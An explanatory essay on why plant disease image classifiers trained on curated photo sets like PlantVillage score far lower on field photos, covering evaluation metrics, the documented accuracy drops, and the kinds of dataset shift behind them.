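# Plant disease models that fail in the field, and what they show about testing AI for robustness

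## How plant disease classifiers are built and tested

A plant disease classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a plant and labels it with the crop and either a disease ("tomato, late blight") or the word "healthy". Millions of farmers now have access to such programs through phone apps. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) reported 99.35% accuracy on test photos from the same collection as the training photos, but about 31% on photos from other sources.

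*Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, a profile by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, describes how the Plantix app works. A farmer uploads a photograph of a sick plant, a model matches its visual patterns to those of labelled images, and the app returns a diagnosis with treatment advice in the farmer's language. The app covers about 800 kinds of symptom in 60 crops and serves nearly 10 million farmers a year.

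The intended users are mostly smallholders, families who farm a few hectares with little machinery. Mohanty and colleagues cite figures showing that smallholders account for more than 80% of agricultural production in the developing world. They have traditionally relied on extension officers, who are government-employed farm advisers, for help with sick crops, but there are too few officers. Kenya has one for every 1,093 farms and India one for every 1,162, GSMA reports, while the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommends one for every 400. *How AI is helping Nigerian farmers tackle crop diseases, improve farm decisions* (Alo, 2026) describes farmers who wait days for an agronomist to visit. Phones are easier to get, and the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that Indian smallholders already get advice on crops and pests through basic smartphones. Officers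 and other specialists are potential users too, since an app that handles the routine cases would leave them more time for the hard ones.

### From photograph to label

For most of the past decade the standard design has been the convolutional neural network (CNN). To a computer a photo is a grid of numbers, and Mohanty and colleagues shrank each of theirs to 256 by 256 pixels. The first layer of a CNN passes small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a high value wherever it meets a particular simple pattern, such as an edge or a patch of yellow. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, so later layers can pick out combinations, for instance a brown spot with a pale centre. The last layer produces one number for each possible label. A formula known as softmax turns these numbers, z₁ to zₙ, into positive values that add up to 1:

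pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The model's answer is the label with the largest p, and developers often read p as the model's confidence. Because the network has no output for "none of these", it returns one of its n labels for every photo, including photos of diseases that are not on the list.

A network learns to recognise late blight from labelled photos, not from rules that someone has written. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, about 60 million in AlexNet and 5 million in GoogLeNet, the two networks that Mohanty and colleagues tried. Training means feeding in small batches of photos, measuring how far the output is from the right label, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The researchers ran the whole training set through each network 30 times and got their best results from transfer learning, in which developers take a network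 that can already sort everyday photographs and retrain it on leaves. Training took hours on a powerful computer, but the finished network classifies a photo in under a second. The procedure strengthens any pattern that lowers the error on the training photos, whether that pattern is a lesion or an accident of how someone took the picture.

A CNN with 38 labels needs new labelled photos and more training to recognise a 39th. Vision-language models (VLMs) are less restricted. Developers train them on very large collections of images together with text, so the models link pictures to words and a user can ask about a disease by name or description. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding* (2026) calls this ability "open-vocabulary recognition". The ability suits conversation. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer who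 photographs her maize for a chat app and talks to it in Kikuyu.

Some newer systems put a VLM inside an agent, a program that works through a task in several steps. The agent in *SAGE* (2026) identifies which part of the plant is visible, narrows down the candidate diseases using written symptom descriptions, compares the photo with labelled reference images one at a time, and gives a diagnosis with a record of its steps. It can take on a new crop without retraining, but someone has to supply the list of candidate diseases. CNNs remain common, and Rasul (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Agriculture*, counted them in 174 of 582 papers, compared with 143 for transformers, the newer design that most VLMs use.

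### How researchers score a classifier

A model that had memorised its training photos would score perfectly on them but be useless on any others. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, in which they shuffle the collection, set part of it aside, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. A common split is 80% for training and 20% for testing. Some teams also set aside a third portion for tuning the model, as in the 7:2:1 split in *A Vision-Language Foundation Model for Leaf Disease Identification* (2025). An external test uses photos gathered separately from the training collection. It is much rarer because researchers have to find and label a second set of images.

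The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test photos with the right label. It can mislead when some classes are much larger than others. Suppose a test set has photos of 90 healthy potato leaves and 10 with late blight. A classifier marks 6 leaves as blighted, and 4 of them are. Its accuracy is 92%, even though it missed 6 of the 10 blighted leaves and mislabeled 2 healthy ones.

Two other measures separate those kinds of error. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, here 4 of 6 for late blight. Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier finds, here 4 of 10. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low.

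| Class | Photos | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Late blight | 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the class scores, 0.73 in this case. Each class counts equally however few photos it has, so the missed blight lowers macro-F1 more than it lowers accuracy. A program that always answered "healthy" would reach 90% accuracy on the same leaves, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47. Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026) warn in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* that high overall accuracy can hide poor results on the rarer diseases.

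Missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences for a farmer. *BananaVLM* (2026) emphasizes recall when the task is to separate healthy from diseased plants, on the grounds that missing a disease is considerably worse. VLMs are harder to score because they answer in sentences. The paper's scoring rule accepts any answer that contains the name of the correct disease, so a reply that listed three diseases, one of them correct, would pass.

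### PlantVillage

Most of the high scores in this field come from one collection of leaf photos, PlantVillage. The biologist David Hughes of Penn State and the epidemiologist Marcel Salathé, later at the Swiss university EPFL, founded PlantVillage as a website where growers could ask questions about crop health. In November 2015 they released more than 50,000 labelled leaf photos through it. Until then, according to Penn State's *Smartphones enlisted in the battle versus crop disease* (2015), developers could not find enough public images of crop diseases to train an algorithm.

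A team of two technicians took most of the pictures described in *An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015), working at research stations attached to American universities. They picked leaves from field trials of crops with a known disease, laid each leaf on grey or black paper, and photographed it outdoors with a compact Sony camera, sometimes in strong sun and sometimes under cloud. They usually took four to seven pictures of each leaf, turning it between shots. Afterwards the team cropped away much of the background and rotated the images so that the leaf tips pointed up. Plant pathologists diagnosed the disease on the spot, and in many cases they had infected the crop themselves.

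The result is 54,309 images of 14 crops. (Later papers give 54,305 or 54,306. *Multi-output Deep-Supervised Classifier Chains for Plant Pathology* (2025) explains that a figure of 61,486 refers to a 2019 version with artificially altered copies.) The images fall into 38 classes, each pairing a crop with a condition. Of these, 26 are diseases or mite damage and 12 are healthy leaves. Class sizes are very uneven, ranging from 152 photos of healthy potato leaves to 5,507 of orange leaves with citrus greening. Tomato alone makes up a third of the collection. Five crops have only one class each. The soybean, blueberry and raspberry leaves are all healthy, and the orange and squash leaves are all diseased.

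Many papers describe these as laboratory images. Hilal and colleagues label PlantVillage "Lab", and *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection* (2025) describes all the photos as taken in laboratory environments. The location is wrong, though "laboratory" fairly describes how uniform the pictures look. "Curated image set" is a more accurate term for photos collected under a fixed procedure, usually showing one detached leaf on a plain background. A field photo shows a plant where it grows, in natural light, with other vegetation behind it and any damage it has.

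PlantVillage became the standard collection largely because it was big, free and ready to use. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, compared seven public collections and found that the next largest had 4,407 images. Bigger sets of field photos existed, such as PDD271, which has about 220,000 images, but Hilal and colleagues list it as private. PlantVillage's founders also encouraged competition from the start, and AIcrowd's *PlantVillage Disease Classification Challenge* invited programmers to submit models for ranking, with mean F1 across the 38 classes as one of the criteria. Once many teams have published scores on the same photos, a new team has good reason to use them too, because it can compare its results with theirs without extra work.

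Nearly all published scores are high. Most papers that use PlantVillage report accuracies above 98%, according to Noyan. Rasul found a median of 98.1% across 62 studies of disease detection, and attributes the high figure largely to controlled collections such as PlantVillage. Larger datasets have appeared since, but *SAGE*, which includes PlantVillage among its 839,000 images, still ranks it as the most widely used repository in the field.

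### The inference from test score to field

The photos were always intended for an app. Penn State announced in 2015 that farmers would be able to photograph an infected crop and get an instant diagnosis with treatment advice. When the first network was ready, EPFL's press release *PlantVillage* presented it as a successful proof of concept for diagnosis by smartphone. Mohanty and colleagues saw in their test result "a clear path toward smartphone-assisted crop disease diagnosis". But they also asked for more realistic photos, noted that laboratory tests remain more reliable than visual symptoms, and meant the tool to supplement existing diagnosis. Inferring from a test score that a tool will be useful still depends on four premises.

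1. The test images resemble the photos that users will take.
2. A high score requires recognising disease.
3. The labels are true, and the unit scored is the one users need.
4. Users can act well on the answers and catch errors.

Therefore a high test score means good diagnoses in use.

If a premise were false, the score would be much weaker evidence that the classifier is good, but this would not prove that the classifier is bad.

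How well a test score predicts accuracy in use depends mostly on how closely the test photos resemble the photos that farmers will send in. If the test photos were a random sample of those photos, the score would directly estimate accuracy in use, and it would hardly matter how the model reached its answers. Hughes and Salathé include the need for similarity in their account of machine learning as finding patterns in one data set in order to draw inferences about "another, similar dataset". A random split makes the test photos similar to the training photos, but it doesn't make either set more like photos from farms. A larger test set doesn't help with that either. A fifth of PlantVillage is roughly 10,900 photos, enough to pin down a score of 99.35% to within about 0.15 percentage points if one treats the photos as independent, but that precision applies only to accuracy on PlantVillage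 photos.

In practice the resemblance is never exact, so it matters what the model has learned. Symptoms appear in both curated and field photos, so a model that relies on them has a better chance of coping with a new background than one that relies on something else. In PlantVillage, five crops have only one class each, so a model can get their full labels right by identifying the crop alone. Those crops supply 14,305 photos, or 26% of the collection. Mohanty and colleagues worried that their networks might be learning the lighting or the camera set-up, so they also trained versions on greyscale images and on leaves with the background removed.

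PlantVillage's labels are fairly reliable, since pathologists were present in the field and had often introduced the disease themselves. The way models are scored is more doubtful. A held-out test scores single photos and usually counts every mistake the same, whereas a grower has to make a decision about a plant or a whole field. A test can also be too hard if it asks the model to name the crop as well as the disease, since growers, as Mohanty and colleagues point out, know which crop they planted.

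Testing a classifier on photos shows how often its labels are correct, but not whether users will act well on them. A farmer who gets a label still has to choose a treatment, pay for it and apply it in time, and has to notice when the label is wrong, often without an agricultural officer to ask. How good the tool needs to be also depends on what the farmer would otherwise have relied on. Rob Strey, a founder of Plantix, told GSMA that the app's accuracy exceeds 90% and that human experts typically manage 60–70%. The figures are comparable only if the app and the experts were tested on the same cases, and GSMA's profile doesn't explain how either figure was measured.

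## How large the documented drops are

A reported drop is the difference between two test scores, and the tests often differ in more than the photos. The list of diseases may also change, and sometimes the training data. The drop from 99.35% to about 31% comes from a fairly clean comparison, because Mohanty and colleagues changed the test photos but kept the same labels and training collection.

### The 31% result

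To get photos from outside PlantVillage, Mohanty and colleagues downloaded pictures from Bing Image Search and IPM Images, an online picture library, and checked them by eye. This gave them one set of 121 photos and another of 119. Their networks correctly labeled 31.40% of the first set (38 photos) and 31.69% of the second. (The second figure doesn't match a whole number of photos, since 37 out of 119 is 31.09% and 38 is 31.93%.) The networks did far better than random guessing among the 38 labels, which would be right 2.63% of the time.

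A test on 121 photos leaves a good deal to luck. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy on photos of this kind:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, 38/121, n is the number of photos, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 24% to 40%. Even the top of that range is 59 points below the held-out score, so chance can't explain the drop. But the range is wide enough that a later model scoring 36% on a similar set of photos would not clearly be an improvement.

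When Mohanty and colleagues trained on 20% of PlantVillage instead of 80%, their best network still reached 98.21% accuracy on the remaining photos. Removing three quarters of the training photos therefore lowered accuracy by about one point, while testing on photos from a different source lowered it by about 68.

The 31% may slightly overstate the networks' accuracy in practice. The researchers report the best network for each external set. For the first set, this was a network trained on leaves with the background removed, and for the second, it was one trained on ordinary colour photos. If they picked these networks by their scores on the same photos, as the wording suggests, a developer who had to choose one network in advance would probably have done a little worse.

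The networks scored higher when any of their five highest-ranked answers could count as correct. The right label was among those five in 52.89% of cases in the first set and 65.61% in the second, compared with about 13% for five random guesses. An extension officer might find such a shortlist useful, although it omitted the right answer in almost half of the first set.

Mohanty and colleagues also tried an easier and more realistic task, in which the crop is known and the network only has to choose among that crop's classes. They left out crops with only one class. Accuracy on the first set rose to 47.8%, but the shorter list of choices also raised the accuracy of random guessing to 22.5%. On the second set, the network reached 54.5%, compared with 31.4% for random guessing.

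One way to compare the two tasks is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, the score for the first set rises from 0.30 when the crop is unknown to 0.33 when it is known, and the score for the second rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer labels to choose from. A farmer would still benefit, since an app that asks for the crop first would be right about half the time instead of a third. But even when given the crop, the networks were poor at telling its diseases apart.

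Later papers sometimes present this as a field test. Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026), for example, describe it in *AgriPath* as accuracy on "field images". Mohanty and colleagues said the images came from trusted online sources, such as university extension services. Their printed example is an extension slide of an apple leaf with cedar rust, which they found among the top 20 Bing results for that disease. Extension services publish pictures to show what a disease looks like, so these photos probably have clearer symptoms than the ones a farmer would send. But a farmer in one region meets a few common diseases, whereas the first set spread 121 photos over more than 30 classes, which may have made the test harder. The result shows that the networks did badly on pictures from other sources, but it doesn't estimate how often an app would be right on a farm.

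### AgriPath's three ways of training

In *AgriPath*, Mooraj and colleagues describe a much larger experiment. They merged 12 public collections into one of 111,307 photos, covering 16 crops and 65 classes. They labeled all photos from PlantVillage and two smaller curated sets, of rice and olive leaves, as "lab", and all photos from the other nine collections as "field". For the experiments, they cut the total to 28,482 photos to make the classes closer in size, and used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

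Mooraj and colleagues compared seven models. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are CNNs pretrained to classify everyday photographs. SigLIP and CLIP are contrastive VLMs, which learn to match images with captions. The researchers left these two unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their output. SmolVLM and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL are generative VLMs, which write their answers as text. An answer that matched none of the 65 labels counted as wrong.

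Each model was trained three times, once on all the training photos, once on the lab photos alone, and once on the field photos alone. The table gives macro-F1 on each kind of test photo, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | All photos: lab test | All photos: field test | Lab only: lab test | Lab only: field test | Field only: lab test | Field only: field test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 69.9 | 96.7 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 73.2 |
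| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.1 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 6.3 | 12.8 | 78.8 |
| SigLIP | 93.1 | 72.9 | 94.9 | 13.5 | 19.8 | 75.6 |
| CLIP | 95.6 | 74.5 | 95.8 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 77.0 |
| SmolVLM 500M | 92.9 | 68.7 | 94.5 | 18.3 | 10.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 92.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 23.8 | 15.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.1 | 24.6 | 20.7 | 73.8 |

After lab-only training, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 97.5 on lab photos and 6.3 on field photos. ResNet-50 scored only 4.3 in the field. A program that picked labels at random scored 1.9 on the two kinds of photo combined. Mooraj and colleagues tried nine combinations of training settings for each CNN, and ConvNeXt's field score stayed below 8 in all of them, so unlucky settings don't explain the drop. The VLMs' scores also fell sharply, but they kept a larger share of their lab scores than the CNNs did. The two Qwen models kept the most, just over a quarter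 each.

When trained only on field photos, both CNNs scored above 73 on field photos but only about 13 on lab photos, even though lab photos have plain backgrounds and even lighting. So the difficulty of field photos can't fully explain the drops. Scores also fall when a model is tested on an unfamiliar kind of photo, whichever kind it was trained on.

Mooraj and colleagues argue that the loss is larger from lab to field than from field to lab, because field photos prepare a model for simpler pictures. The table supports this for the CNNs and the contrastive VLMs. They make the same claim about the generative VLMs, but the evidence for it is weaker. The lab-to-field loss is always larger in points, partly because the lab scores start higher. As a share of the starting score, SmolVLM lost 81% going from lab to field and 84% going the other way, and the smaller Qwen model lost 73% and 79%.

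### Diseases missing from the training photos

Lighting and backgrounds explain only part of the fall from 97.5 to 6.3. Some of the 65 classes have only lab photos or only field photos. If a disease appears only in the field collections, a model trained on lab photos has no examples from which to learn that label, so it would fail on that disease even if someone photographed it on grey paper.

The effect on the score follows from the definition. Macro-recall is the average recall over all the classes in the test. Suppose that a share u of those classes was absent from training. Their recall is 0, and the recall of the others is at most 1, so

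macro-recall ≤ u × 0 + (1 − u) × 1 = 1 − u

F1 is also 0 for a class that the model never identifies correctly, which means that macro-F1 has the same ceiling.

The paper's list of source collections gives a lower limit for u. PlantVillage supplies 38 classes, the lab rice collection 4 and the olive collection 3, so at most 45 of the 65 classes have any lab photos, and at least 20 have none. At least 10 classes, including orange leaves with citrus greening and all three olive classes, have no field photos. The field test therefore covers at most 55 classes, and lab-only training left out at least 20 of them, or 36%. The CNNs could not have scored above 64 on that test, even if they had classified every photo from the other classes correctly.

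In practice the ceiling was lower still. A CNN has to give every photo some label, so each photo of an untrained disease becomes a false alarm in another class and reduces that class's precision. The size of this effect depends on the number of such photos, which probably made up around half of the field test. The average class has about 438 photos, 44 of them in the test, and if a class has only field photos, all 44 go into the field test. The 20 mixed classes that Mooraj and colleagues examined individually had between 11 and 23 field test photos each.

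A rough calculation shows how much the untrained classes lower the score. If a model labeled every photo of a trained disease correctly and spread the other half of the photos evenly over the same labels, each trained class would have a recall of 100 and a precision of 50, which gives an F1 of 67. Averaging in the zeros for the untrained classes lowers macro-F1 to about 42, which is what a model that made no avoidable mistakes might have scored. ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 6.3, about a seventh of that. The untrained classes make the drop look much larger than the change in image conditions alone would, but they don't account for all of it.

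The same problem affects the opposite test, though less severely. The lab test has at most 45 classes, and at least 10 of them have no field photos, so field-only models can score at most about 78, compared with 64 for lab-only models. That favours the field-only models, so part of the asymmetry that Mooraj and colleagues found among the CNNs may come from which diseases each collection contains.

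The ceiling doesn't strictly apply to generative VLMs, because they can name diseases they learned about before being trained on these photos. Without that training, the larger Qwen model scored 66.9 when choosing among four options, but only 10.6 when given the full list of labels. Some of the VLMs' lead after lab-only training may therefore come from knowing more disease names rather than from coping better with field photos.

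### Classes with both kinds of photo

Mooraj and colleagues also looked at individual classes, using models trained on lab and field photos together. In 12 classes with a balance of lab and field photos, the CNN's field F1 was 82.0, which was 11.8 points below its lab score. The gap was 14.7 points for the contrastive VLM and 10.6 for the generative one. In 8 other classes, where lab photos dominated the training data, the CNN's field F1 was 72.1 and its gap was 26.4 points. The VLMs' gaps were also larger in these classes, but the increase was about half the CNN's.

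The 12 balanced classes have only 11 to 23 field photos each, or 132 to 276 in all, so an accuracy of around 82% is uncertain by roughly 5 points either way. The three models differ by less than that on these classes. The difference between the balanced and the lab-dominant classes is larger, but the two groups contain different diseases, and some may be harder to recognise.

The 11.8-point figure is a fair estimate of the gap that remains once developers have enough field photos to train on. It isn't a corrected version of the 91-point fall, because the training data changed as well as the test. Restricting the test to these classes removes the problem of missing diseases, but these models had also learned from field photos of the same diseases. To measure how a lab-only model would do, one would have to score the lab-only models on only the classes that both kinds of collection share.

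The models still made several kinds of errors after mixed training. ResNet-50 most often misclassified corn with common rust, which it tended to label as Phaeosphaeria leaf spot. For one field photo of a torn and spotted leaf, it gave leaf spot a probability of 66%, while CLIP gave rust 84%. For a blighted potato leaf, CLIP gave 45% to late blight and 42% to early blight, two diseases that need different treatment. The generative models sometimes wrote answers that were outside the list, such as "icelandic raspberry", or too vague to score, such as "leaf spot". Of the answers that matched no label, 39.7% were blank.

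### From PlantVillage to PlantDoc

Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) ran a test with much better matched labels in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*. They trained a small CNN, ResNet-18, on PlantVillage and tested it on part of PlantDoc, a collection of 2,569 photos with cluttered backgrounds and uneven lighting. PlantVillage includes every crop in PlantDoc, so unlike in *AgriPath*, no crop in the test is missing from the training data.

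Macro-F1 for disease fell from 98.91 on held-out PlantVillage photos to 11.46 on PlantDoc. The PlantDoc test had only about 514 photos, but the score varied little across five training runs, with a standard deviation of about one point. Macro-F1 for crop also fell, from 99.39 to 23.29. Nalwanga and colleagues built a second version that first identifies the crop and then passes the photo to a separate classifier for that crop's diseases, and it scored 12.88. If the first step gets the crop wrong, the second always gets the disease wrong, so this design can't help much when crop errors are so common.

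The 87-point drop combines two effects. PlantDoc is a harder test than PlantVillage, and the network was trained on a different kind of photo from those in PlantDoc. When Nalwanga and colleagues trained the same network on PlantDoc, it still reached only 57.37 on held-out PlantDoc photos. On that basis, about 42 points of the drop come from the harder test and about 46 from the difference in training photos.

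The split is only approximate because PlantDoc has about a twentieth as many photos as PlantVillage. A network trained on more PlantDoc photos would probably have scored above 57, and more of the drop would then be due to the change of pictures. The PlantDoc network still scored five times as high on PlantDoc as the PlantVillage network did, with far less training data. Part of the reason may be that networks trained on PlantVillage rely on the background, since *TinyCNN* (2026) links the same drop to model attention shifting away from the leaf.

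The network trained on PlantDoc scored 31.87 on PlantVillage. Nalwanga and colleagues point out that this is nearly three times the score of the network trained on PlantVillage and tested on PlantDoc. They suggest that training on cluttered photos produces features that partly carry over to clean ones. That may be right, but PlantVillage is also the easier test, which would raise almost any network's score. The result is still 25 points below the PlantDoc network's score on its own held-out photos, even though other models label PlantVillage photos almost perfectly.

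Other teams have found much smaller drops between the same two collections. Talaat, Tawfik and Shaban (2026), in *GreenAid*, review a study in which a standard transformer trained on PlantVillage got 48% of PlantDoc photos right and an improved version got 68%. They also cite a combination of several networks that scored 99.69% on PlantVillage, 83% on the field photos in FieldPlant, and 60% on PlantDoc. Some of the difference between 11 and 68 comes from scoring, since the 11 is a macro-F1 and the 68 is an accuracy. The networks also differ, and the lists of classes may too. The size of the drop from PlantVillage to PlantDoc therefore depends on the model and the measure, and a figure for it means little without both.

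Talaat and colleagues call the loss of accuracy between laboratory and field "the most consequential finding across recent studies", but the main result they report for their own app is a score of 98.74% on PlantVillage.

### Collapses and smaller drops

The word "collapse" is fair when a model trained only on curated photos loses most of its score on photos from elsewhere. Mohanty and colleagues' networks lost 68% of their held-out accuracy, and the ResNet-18 that Nalwanga and colleagues trained on PlantVillage lost 88% of its macro-F1. In *AgriPath*, every lab-only model lost at least 73%, although the missing classes exaggerate those losses. A model that collapses in this sense can still do better than chance, as Mohanty and colleagues' networks did with 31% accuracy, 12 times the rate of random guessing. The models that scored 60% and 68% on PlantDoc also had large drops, but they kept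 more than half of their score, so "collapse" is too strong a word for them.

The gaps are smaller when the training data includes field photos. *AgriPath*'s models trained on its full dataset scored between 14 and 27 points lower on field photos than on lab photos. *Crop-saving with AI*, a review of the field, describes a tomato study that used six disease classes and a mix of lab and field photos. Its best network had 99.60% accuracy on lab photos and 93.70% on field photos, a gap of about 6 points. Even so, errors rose from 4 in every 1,000 photos to 63.

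Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assembled photos of 14 diseases of apple, potato and tomato for *Enhancing practicality of deep learning for crop disease identification under field conditions*, published in *Pest Management Science*. Average accuracy was 98.22% under lab conditions, 91.76% under mixed conditions, and 71.55% in the field. These averages may not come from a single lab-trained model tested under all three conditions.

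Tian and colleagues tested five families of CNN in various sizes, and accuracy in the field ranged only from 68.56% to 73.81%. The best and worst networks differed by about 5 points, compared with 27 between lab and field. Training separate models for each crop reduced confusion between diseases of different crops but slightly increased confusion between diseases of the same crop, which fits the modest gain that Mohanty and colleagues saw when the crop was known.

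*Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 220,000 field photos of several crops. When the training and test photos came from the same field, models had a macro-F1 between 98.2 and 99.5, about as high as the usual results on PlantVillage. Photos from one field resemble each other in plant variety, background and camera, and the same analysis found that models had trouble maintaining their performance in new fields. A developer who used only field photos but split them at random could therefore still get a score that is too optimistic for a neighboring farm.

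Field photos are not always harder to classify than laboratory photos. *Disease Classification in Eggplant Using Pre-trained VGG16 and MSVM* reports that a CNN combined with an older type of classifier performed better overall on leaves photographed in the field than on leaves photographed in the laboratory. The researchers were surprised, and thought one important reason was that the laboratory lighting had left the symptoms of some diseases invisible.

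## What changes between the test set and the field

A drop in score shows that two sets of photos differ, but not how. To separate the possible differences, let P(x, y) be the probability that a photo picked at random from a source is image x with true label y. The assumption that test images resemble users' photos means that P(x, y) is nearly the same for both sources.

There are two ways to break this probability into parts:

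P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) describes how common each kind of image is, and P(y | x) is the chance that image x shows disease y. P(y) describes how common each disease is, and P(x | y) describes what photos of disease y look like.

### Five kinds of shift

In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. PlantVillage's technicians photographed a blighted tomato leaf on grey paper. A farmer might photograph a similar leaf in evening light, against soil and weeds, and a pathologist would still call it late blight. A new variety with darker leaves would also change the images without changing the diagnosis. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes a change in the camera or its settings (acquisition shift) from a change in the subjects (population shift). Adjusting colour and brightness may undo an acquisition shift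 but not a population shift.

In **prevalence shift**, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. After a wet month, late blight might affect a third of a district's potato plants instead of one in fifty, but blighted leaves look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this label shift and describes it as a reasonable assumption in diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms.

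In **concept shift**, P(y | x) changes, so the same photo should get a different label. Suppose one team labels each maize leaf with only its worst disease, and another lists every disease on the leaf. If a leaf has a lot of rust and a little gray leaf spot, the first team labels it as rust, and the second labels it as both rust and gray leaf spot.

**Severity shift** changes P(x | y), because the photos of any disease are a mix of its stages, s:

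P(x | y) = Σₛ P(s | y) P(x | y, s)

A potato leaf with late blight has a few dark specks in the first days, then turns brown and limp. If the training photos mostly show limp leaves and users mostly send photos of specks, P(s | y) has changed, even though each stage looks the same as before. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the general case, sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change. Castro and colleagues' "manifestation shift" also covers changes in the form the disease takes, such as when a new crop variety reacts to the same virus with different symptoms.

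An **unseen class** has P(y) = 0 in training but not in use. A classifier trained only on healthy potato leaves and two kinds of blight cannot correctly label a leaf with a virus. When Mooraj and colleagues trained on lab photos alone, the diseases missing from those photos were unseen classes. Mixed infections are also unseen classes if the classifier can give only one disease per leaf. Five diseases can occur in 26 combinations of two or more, and such a classifier cannot output any of them.

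### Cases that fit more than one kind

Suppose magnesium deficiency and a virus are equally likely to turn a tomato plant's leaves the same yellow. Where the deficiency is nine times as common as the virus, it accounts for 90% of the yellow plants. Where the virus is nine times as common, the deficiency accounts for only 10%. P(y | x), the probability of each cause given the leaf's appearance, has changed only because P(y), how common each cause is, has changed. P(x | y), the probability of the appearance given the cause, is the same in both places. The change in P(y | x) can still look like concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this confusion by defining concept shift as a change in both P(y | x) and P(x | y).

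Severity shift is also covariate shift if an expert could identify every mild case from its photo, because P(y | x) is then the same in both sets. But if the early stages of two diseases look alike in photos, the best label for a faint blotch depends on which disease has more mild cases.

The kinds of shift to expect depend partly on where the labels came from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by editing the picture. Editing a PlantVillage photo usually would not have changed its label, because the diagnosis came from the plant, not the photo. In such cases the disease causes the image, and the likely shifts are in prevalence and symptoms. When people label photos by looking at them, the image causes the label, and differences in labelling rules become a concern. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise calls covariate shift the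 natural assumption when the input causes the label.

Most comparisons between collections change several things at once. Nalwanga and colleagues describe the drop in performance from PlantVillage to PlantDoc as a cross-region gap, because PlantVillage comes from the United States and PlantDoc from India. But the backgrounds, cameras and framing also differ, so the test can't show how much the region matters.

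Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, tried to separate the causes of poor performance on new photos. Paul paired three collections of rice photos from one country, trained CNNs on one collection in each pair and tested them on the other. Macro-F1 averaged 0.72 when the training and test photos came from the same collection and 0.44 when they didn't. Unseen classes can't explain the drop, because Paul used only the classes that both collections contained.

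That comparison understates the problem, because the tests between collections used only two or three classes, while the tests within a collection used all its classes. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two equally common classes and 0.33 with three, which averages 0.44 over Paul's six pairings. The networks therefore did no better than guessing on an unfamiliar collection.

Paul then blacked out everything except the leaf. Macro-F1 rose by 0.066 on average, but the gain varied a lot between pairings and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The background probably accounts for part of the failure, but the photos also differed in lighting and camera, which masking doesn't change.

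### The cassava detector

In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (2019), Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues ran a test that changed fewer things at a time. They trained a detector, a CNN that draws a box around each leaflet and names its condition, on 2,415 photos from experimental cassava fields in Tanzania. Experts had picked the photos with the most severe symptoms, and the team wanted to know whether the model would also recognise milder ones.

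For the field test, an expert chose 40 leaves for each of three problems: cassava mosaic disease, cassava brown streak disease and green mite damage. Half of each group had mild symptoms and half had pronounced ones. The 120 leaves together had 742 leaflets. The researchers photographed the leaves with a phone and ran the detector on the photos using a desktop computer. They also held a Samsung Galaxy S5 over each leaf and recorded ten seconds of the app running live. The detector displayed a box only when its confidence was at least 85%.

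| Test | Symptoms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out photos | Pronounced | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.79 |
| Phone photos | Pronounced | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 |
| Live video | Pronounced | 89.6% | 39.8% | 0.48 |
| Phone photos | Mild | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| Live video | Mild | 81.2% | 15.8% | 0.25 |

The first two rows involve the same diseases at a similar severity, but the plants were different and a phone had replaced the Sony camera that took the training photos. Precision barely changed, so the detector was still usually right when it named a disease. Recall fell from 68% to 39%, which means it now missed about six in ten affected leaflets. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the margin of error is only about 12 points even if each of the 60 leaves counts as a single observation.

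A change in prevalence can't explain the lower recall either. Lipton and colleagues prove that if P(x | y), the distribution of images within each class, stays the same, a fixed classifier recognises the same share of each class however common that class is. Recall fell for all three problems, so the photos of affected leaves must have changed in a way that affected the detector.

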